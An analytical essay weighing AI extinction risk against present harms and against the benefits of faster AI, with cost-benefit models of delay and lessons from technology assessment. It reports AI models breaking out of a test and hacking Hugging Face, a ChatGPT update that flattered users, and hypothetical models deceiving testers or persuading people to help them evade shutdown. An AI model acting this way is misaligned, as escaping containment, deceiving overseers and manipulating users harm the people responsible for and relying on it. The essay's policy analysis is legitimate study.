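Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts, but most of them could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, only the +0.18 in the first experiment was clearly significant.

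The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. People who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter a little less if they happened. The third experiment, which was larger, did not replicate this. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.29, so its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. There could still be a small distraction effect, but it is unlikely to be as large as the second experiment suggested.

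The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them. But they still rated immediate harms as more likely. They also rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is strange given that one kind includes human extinction.

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd borrows the idea of a "Promethean gap" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can produce far more than they can imagine. She writes that people can imagine one dead child, but no one can photograph the extinction of humanity. If she is right, extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing from the campaigners' side, similarly report that messages about extinction have not produced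 lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". This goes too far, because Hoes said only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

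The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. More importantly, participants could give every harm the highest rating, but governments have to divide a limited budget and limited parliamentary time among the harms. The experiments could therefore have found no effect on opinion even if extinction warnings had changed decisions about money and law.

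### Laws, budgets and careers

O'Sullivan argues that political attention focuses on future systems, and his main evidence is about law. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which was set up to study extreme risks. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, but concedes that it tries to regulate present harms.

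The executive order is a poor example. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, so it was no longer protecting anyone from either kind of harm.

Britain is a better example. Three of the four sessions on risk at its 2023 AI Safety Summit concerned extreme dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as weapons, so the government shifted attention from bias to other existing harms as well as speculative ones.

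California shows how hard it is to establish a trade-off. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the critics would predict. In 2025 he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk and vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. Those two decisions fit O'Sullivan's argument well, but Newsom objected to the bill's burden on business, which has nothing to do with extinction. In the same month he also signed a law to protect children from harmful chatbots.

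Spending can also be a misleading measure, because if alarm about extinction makes the whole AI budget grow, present harms can get more money even as their share shrinks. Something like this may have happened among American charities. In November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work that was mostly about AI's present effects on society, though nobody knows what they would have promised without the alarm.

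The critics' claim is most plausible for careers. O'Sullivan writes that young researchers see where the money and prestige are, and choose superintelligence over present harms. A student can write only one doctoral thesis, so a thesis on superintelligence can mean one fewer on present harms. But that depends on what the student would have done otherwise. If they would have worked at a bank, their decision to study superintelligence doesn't reduce research on bias.

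Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, but most of their examples are easy to check. Lennard's own evidence also supports their conclusion. By September 2026, after more than three years of public warnings about extinction, opposition to data centres and to AI in schools had grown into a movement across party lines, which suggests that the warnings had not distracted people much from these issues.

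### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. O'Sullivan adds that executives make themselves indispensable by warning of a danger that only they claim to understand. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ties the warnings to an investment bubble in computer chips that quickly lose value, and argues that talk of a machine takeover hides a corporate takeover that is already happening. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

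AI companies may have found warnings of extinction useful and adopted them, but the history doesn't fit the idea that the industry invented them. Bostrom published his paper 13 years before OpenAI existed, and Ball himself mentions that such warnings go back years. Yudkowsky has demanded policies that would put the companies out of business. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job.

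Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings drive investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of something similar in 2024, complaining that its employment agreements discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to regulators. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the September alarm, whereas a sales campaign would be meant to raise them.

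A slowdown could still suit the leading companies. If they all slow down together, none falls behind, and each can spend less on competing. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would also keep out smaller rivals. A company's support for rules that would hurt its own business is a better test of its sincerity. When California debated its first bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, Musk supported it, Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and OpenAI opposed it. By that test, the warnings seem to have been more sincere at some companies than at others.

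Such motives affect how much a warning counts as evidence, just as financial motives do for optimistic claims. Samrat X and Sharma sensibly point out that the companies may be trying to fool people and that AI may also be deadly. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that if companies say their own technology threatens human existence, the public that pays for it should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. This argument applies whether or not the companies are sincere.

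### Is the danger unreal?

If extinction by AI were impossible, any attention to it would be wasted, and much of the distraction argument would follow. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to calling it impossible in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he wrote in September that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that many key innovations would have to come first. Two months later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This makes confident claims about what these systems can't do look risky, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes the more cautious position that the danger is not close but people will eventually have to deal with it.

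Other sceptics accept that such a machine might exist but think people could stop it. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose solution to a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off. Blake Richards and other AI researchers argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so people would have many chances to intervene.

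Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets and talk people into helping it. But the definition doesn't show whether engineers can build such a machine, or how long it would depend on power stations that people run. Their reply works better against Pinker. His advice would certainly succeed if everyone took it, but several companies are trying to build a superintelligence, so people would have to stop them first.

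None of this gives a reliable probability, and Hinton is right that nobody has one. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. It argues that with enough at stake, even a modest chance deserves serious discussion. Critics who call the danger speculative have shown that it is uncertain, but not that it is negligible.

### Present and future harms as one problem

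Many of the harms cross the boundary that the two sides dispute. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, Newport saw ordinary negligence. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do in the process. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would see a small version of the disaster they expect, in which a machine pursues its goal by means that nobody intended. Both would want stronger barriers around the test and less hurry to run it.

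Keep The Future Human, an online essay against building superhuman AI, starts from harms that readers can already see, such as job losses and an arms race in automated weapons, and extends each to a future with far more powerful machines. AlgorithmWatch, which concentrates on present harms, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects human-level AI as the sole focus. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly causes disaster, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up and make each other worse. For instance, if floods of faked video teach people to distrust official announcements, a government will find it harder to respond to an engineered virus. On her account, fighting disinformation also reduces existential risk.

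Some critics conclude that nobody needs to study takeovers by machines. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this argument in which every route to extinction involves human failings such as recklessness or greed, which there are other good reasons to restrain. They reply that people can't tell which failings matter most without studying the disasters each might cause. For example, a regulator who had never considered that a model might deceive its testers would see no reason to check for it.

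Preventing extinction overlaps only partly with reducing technology's other harms. Amazon's timing of its warehouse workers is not an early stage of extinction, and a perfectly controlled AI could do it just as well. A government could prevent every existential risk without improving these workers' conditions, so people who care about them have to defend them for their own sake.

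## How can large benefits be weighed against a risk of catastrophe?

Advocates of the singularity have a powerful argument against slowing down, which is that delay kills people too. Kurzweil made this point with his question about cancer patients. Dario Amodei accepts the argument, even though he now wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

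### The cost of a year's delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Nobody knows how many of these deaths a superintelligence could prevent, but if it could prevent half, a year's delay would lead to 31 million more deaths, or 0.38% of the world's population.

Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than 0.38 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the median AI researcher's estimate, lowering it to 4.6% would be enough. By the same arithmetic, a delay of more than about 13 years would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the 5% risk entirely.

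The actual harm from a short delay may be smaller. Companies could stop building more powerful general models while medical researchers kept using the existing ones. New drugs would also have to go through clinical trials either way, and a faster AI can't do much to shorten those.

People disagree more about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from. One of his proposals is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay ASI by about four months. On the assumption above, that would mean about 11 million more deaths, and the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by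 0.13 percentage points. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the deaths caused by delay become a serious objection for anyone who thinks the risk was only a few per cent to begin with.

### Counting future generations

These sums include only people alive today, but Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. He imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settlement.

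Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization would flourish for a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses 1% of its value, the same expected loss as a 1% risk that it never starts. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

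The result depends on the future being extremely long. Suppose something other than AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year, and only a superintelligence could remove this danger. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk, so reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten years instead of ten million.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policy on this kind of reasoning, because it implies that they should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think governments don't need it anyway, since standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

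### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, because those people need the technology to arrive before they die. His 2026 paper develops this point in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without an operation. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

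His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would therefore lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

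Bostrom recognizes that people can also launch later, and asks how long they should wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk of disaster. While people wait, some of them die, but the launch becomes safer for the rest. His formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

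(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%, a level the risk reaches in eight months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the wait is a little over nine years. But if it starts at 20% and falls by only a twentieth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the extra safety is too small to justify the deaths in the meantime.

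Bostrom's value for *m*₀ overstates the harm of short delays. It implies that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real figure. He assumes a constant death rate, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With realistic death rates, the wait in the first example grows from eight months to roughly a decade, by which time the risk would be about 7%. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on the two averages.

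He also allows for people who would value an extra year less if they already expected to live for centuries. As he says, few people would flip a coin if heads doubled their remaining years and tails killed them at once. But his adjustment is mild. If they didn't also discount the future, people with the preferences he assumes would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, a gamble many real people would surely refuse.

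Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is often to develop superintelligence quickly but pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is sensible if developers do pause. But a company would have to hold back its most valuable product just when it was ready to sell, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects.

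The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom is less committed to the argument than this suggests. In the paper's discussion on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. When a critic there objected that society should not make decisions on this basis, the reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

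### Jones's model of when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) examines the same dilemma with wealth in place of long life. He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

In his model, consumption per person starts at *c*₀ and grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs. After *T* years it has reached *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). Each year also brings a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−δ*T*). A utility function *u*(*c*) measures how good life is at each level of consumption, and death counts as zero. Society chooses *T* to make the following as large as possible:

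e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*).

Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction *g*. This is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. But there is a chance δ of losing everything people have, which is worth *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the expected loss has grown as large as the gain, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *g*/δ.

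The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so the left side starts at roughly 6. He sets *g* at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, which he calls "completely made up". The right side is then 10, and the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

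How long the AI runs before the value of a year of life reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Consumption, *c*, starts at 1. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when people are about 55 times as rich. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If utility has a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. This takes about 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

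The answers differ so much because the two functions place different values on extra consumption for people who are already comfortable. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people become, so the possible gains have no limit. With a curvature of 2, each doubling improves life by half as much as the one before. The average American starts at 6 on this scale, and infinite wealth would bring them only to 7. They already have six-sevenths of the most that consumption could give them, so it makes little sense to risk it all for the rest.

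The yearly risk matters just as much. Jones calculated the results for 1% and 2%, and his formula also gives the other two rows:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Logarithmic utility | Curvature of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 140 years, total risk 50% | 11 years, total risk 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, total risk 33% | 4.5 years, total risk 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, total risk 10% | 11 months, total risk 1% |
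| 2% | Never start | Never start |

At a 2% risk, the right side of the equation is 5, which is less than the value of a year of life at the start, so the AI is too dangerous to use. In the logarithmic column, making the AI safer raises the total risk of extinction because society runs it for so much longer.

Jones prefers a curvature above 1, partly because a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility) implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, which he finds "unappealing". Many economists also use values above 1 in other work. But if people choose the curvature partly because they like the answer, the model can't give them an independent reason to believe it.

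Other modelling choices can lead to much more caution. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction builds up over time but never exceeds a tiny limit. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, particularly if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast, because then there is more to lose.

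### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones leaves the advocates' argument about disease out of his simple model but includes it in a second one. In this model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI raised growth to 10% a year, or if it immediately made everyone infinitely rich. In each case he also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

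| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than infinite wealth. More wealth adds little for somebody who is already comfortable, but a second century of life could be about as good as the first. Jones says that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", so people can trade one for the other without the gains shrinking towards zero.

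This supports the case of advocates who emphasize medicine well, and it weakens the case of those who mainly promise wealth. However, it justifies taking the risk only if the medical benefits require the dangerous kind of AI. If a narrower system could halve the death rate without endangering anyone, people could live longer without taking the risk, and the acceptable risk from superintelligence would fall towards the lower figures. Bostrom also accepts that if effective treatments for ageing came from elsewhere, it could be reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence.

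In this model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk with a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

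This result differs from that of *Astronomical Waste*, in which concern for future generations leads to extreme caution, because Jones's society must either adopt the AI at once or do without it for ever. If it could wait 50 years for a safer version, someone who cares equally about all generations would wait, since 50 years is very short compared with the whole future. Jones acknowledges that delay might be the best choice while safety research is still reducing the risk. He says his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible, so the 91% figure does not support adopting a dangerous AI today.

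### What the model leaves out

Jones's simple model has one representative person, so nobody gains at anybody else's expense. In reality, people with different levels of consumption would disagree about how long to run the AI, even if everyone's consumption grew equally fast. With a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and a utility function with a curvature of 2, a person who consumes half the American average would want to run it for more than eleven years, the average person for 4.5 years, and a person who consumes twice the average not at all. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

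This should worry critics who present caution as the natural position of disadvantaged people. But it depends on poor people getting their share of the benefits. If most of the new wealth went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same risk of extinction for much less benefit, while the owners might think the risk worth taking even though they are already rich. This misalignment of incentives is one reason not to let the companies choose *T*.

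The model also leaves out harms short of extinction. Some could be included by lowering *g*. If fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs cancelled out four of the ten points of growth, *g*/δ would fall from 10 to 6, and the AI would not be worth starting even with logarithmic utility. The model can't represent other harms, such as a permanent dictatorship that might leave people rich but miserable. Survivors in the model differ only in how much they consume, so that outcome would count as a success.

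The model also leaves out consent. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas a few companies could launch a superintelligence that puts everybody at risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this statement in support of a halt, but concedes that a halt would mean going without some beneficial AI. Dying patients may not consent to going without it. Unanimous consent is impossible, because launching and halting both endanger people who object. But a decision that affects everyone needs more authority than a company's own estimate that the gamble is a good one.

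The risk, δ, is the least certain number in the model. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, and utility is logarithmic, the best fixed plan is to run the AI for about seven and a half years. But 40 years would be best if the risk is really 1%, and society should never start if it is 2%, so it would be far better to find out the risk before deciding.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks when people can't undo what they have built. People learn about a technology by using it more and giving its side effects time to appear. Using it more is risky if it turns out to be dangerous, but waiting postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned, or how far its interests differ from the public's, gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit that changes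 as evidence arrives. That rule protects against the worst case, so a regulator confident about the company's motives might do better on average with a different one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk also depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, accounts for this by assuming that society can spend money to reduce the risk. At the usual American value of $10 million for a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

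In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's original model to include growth without AI and pauses for safety research. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who turn AI down still get richer. Houlden later found a mistake in the code, and in the corrected version pausing was the better choice in some cases where it had not been before. A single figure for the best length of a pause can therefore be much less reliable than it looks.

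*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the risk of catastrophe and the lost benefits separately instead of combining them into one figure. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed brings a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. He considers a company that spends a year using all its computers for safety research, then does the development it would otherwise have done. Because its computing power has grown, this development takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research. Even if that research is considerably less productive than he expects, the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, which amounts to 13% of the value over five years.

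Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so readers can judge the trade-off without first accepting a particular curvature or a lifespan of 1,400 years. The inputs are still uncertain. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research achieved nothing, some rules that slow development would make a catastrophe more likely, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

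## What would a balanced assessment require in practice?

A calculation like Jones's depends on someone estimating the benefits and risks. Since the 1970s, people have tried several ways of judging new technologies. The US Congress set up an office of experts, governments adopted a rule of caution, and the organizers of an AI conference required researchers to describe the harms their own work might do. All of these attempts had weaknesses, which are a good guide to what a fair assessment needs.

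### An office of experts

Technology assessment is the organized study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions. The best-known body to do this was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 so it would not have to rely on the president's officials and on companies for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. For each study, the staff recruited a panel of scientists, business people and campaigners, who criticized the drafts but did not control the final text. The office then described several policies and their likely effects without recommending one. It published about 750 reports.

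One of them, from 1983, was about lie detectors, which many employers used to screen staff. The office found little evidence that they worked for this purpose, and pointed out that screening is the use most likely to flag honest people as liars. Suppose 1,000 employees take a test that is right 90% of the time, and ten of them are thieves. The test flags nine of the thieves, but also 99 honest people. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

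Republicans who had won control of Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. The office cost about $22 million a year, and they wanted to cut their own spending before cutting anyone else's. They also complained that its reports, many of which took more than a year, came too late to be useful. Some conservatives still resented its doubts about Ronald Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles. Even if the office was neutral between the parties, it needed the support of politicians who disliked its conclusions.

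Congress now gets much of this work from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. In 2025 the office assessed the effects of generative AI on people and the environment, but it could not establish how much energy and water the technology used because companies generally did not report the details. Without access to company records, assessors have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

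### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster reports would have helped Congress only up to a point. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that every assessor faces. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories around it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

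The dilemma is only a tendency. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, so ignorance was not the main obstacle there. Nobody foresaw what CFCs would do to the ozone layer, but governments phased them out even though refrigerators all over the world used them by then.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that are easy to correct if predictions turn out to be wrong, rather than try harder to predict the future. AI products vary widely in how easy they are to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to withdraw it within days. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't recall the model. Users' attachment to a product can also make it hard to withdraw, even when its maker is technically able to. When OpenAI removed an older model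 in August 2025, so many people protested that it quickly restored the model for paying customers.

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced in February 2026, describes a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. The experts add that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, so even a careful assessor can't settle the matter in advance. Their report is the most thorough international assessment of AI, but its subject is risk, so a reader who wants to know whether a risk is worth taking has to look elsewhere for the benefits.

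### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly mild, since it doesn't specify which measures to take. A group of scientists and campaigners who met in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and wanted the people who promote an activity to have to prove it safe.

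The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because doing nothing is also risky. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths over the next few years. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The shutdown may still have been reasonable, since it could have prevented another accident, but both shutting down the reactors and running them carried risks.

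Max More, who had attacked Joy's proposal to relinquish some technologies, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. It places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They must account for the harm the restriction would do and the benefits people would lose, and judge technological risks by the same standard as natural risks such as disease. More also wanted decisions to be revisited as evidence arrives.

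These principles give opposite answers when the evidence is poor, because whoever has the burden of proof loses. A simple calculation shows when each is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful, *H* the loss if people allow it and it is harmful, and *B* the benefit they lose if they ban it and it is safe. A ban is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means when

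*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit, a 10% chance of harm is enough to justify a ban. If the benefit is nine times the harm, critics need to show that harm is at least 90% likely. The strong precautionary principle therefore suits technologies that could do permanent damage on a large scale, and More's principle suits those that people can try and then abandon without much loss. Neither principle suits every technology, though supporters of each often write as if theirs did. The *Late Lessons* studies describe many cases where governments needed more precaution, but these cases involve hazards that turned out to be real.

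### Favouring protection

People can try to influence which technologies arrive first, instead of deciding whether to allow a technology. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Unlike fine-grained relinquishment, it also involves choosing what to accelerate. In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described several kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, some defend people against it, and others provide the same benefit by a less risky method.

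Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filters, vaccines and secure software. He also prefers defences that no single authority controls, because a government that watched everybody could stop its opponents as well as many terrorists. Kurzweil relied on defence too, but Buterin pays more attention to who would run it.

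It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them, and in the autumn of 2026 criminals seemed to be benefiting more. Safety research can also make a product more attractive. Paul Christiano and others developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT a success. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had done more good than harm, but critics thought it had brought dangerous systems closer.

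Protective technologies may also lack customers. Cleaner air in schools and stations would protect everyone inside, including people who paid nothing. Companies therefore have little reason to sell it, so governments or charities would have to pay for it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a broad set of defences should include resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't think improving the models can be enough. Resilience also avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma, since a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack even if nobody predicted it.

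They also think institutions need serious reform, and that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. If they are right, a forecast based only on what a model can do will exaggerate how soon the benefits arrive, and probably some of the harms. Slow adoption is less reassuring for harms, because a criminal can adopt a new tool without retraining staff or asking a regulator.

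### When researchers had to write about harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements. Some described specific consequences for specific people, but others were general enough to fit almost any paper. Bias and privacy were common subjects. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that researchers tended to discuss benefits more than harms. Kurzweil and Altman do much the same in their writings, although most of the researchers were not promoting a singularity.

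The result isn't surprising, because an expert on neural networks may know little about labour markets or crime, and researchers don't want to give reviewers a reason to dislike a paper. The organizers had also said they would not reject a paper merely for a weak statement. In 2021 they replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that researchers need better incentives and clearer guidance.

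A scheme at Stanford University gave researchers a stronger incentive. Since 2020, applicants for some AI research grants have had to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a panel of other academics before they can receive the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey thought the process had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports, and Bernstein helped to run the scheme. But the timing makes sense, because a project is much easier to redesign before it starts than after the paper is written.

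### A short list of requirements

These failures suggest six requirements:

- Assessors state what they are comparing the technology with. Japan's reactors looked dangerous on their own, but the alternative also killed people.
- They apply the same standard of evidence to benefits and harms. If a simulation is good enough to establish one, it is good enough to establish the other.
- They count the losers separately, so that a good average does not hide them.
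- They keep reversible and irreversible harms apart, because people can learn from the former by trial and error.
- They are independent of whoever sells the technology, and they have access to its records and funding that an annoyed politician can't easily remove.
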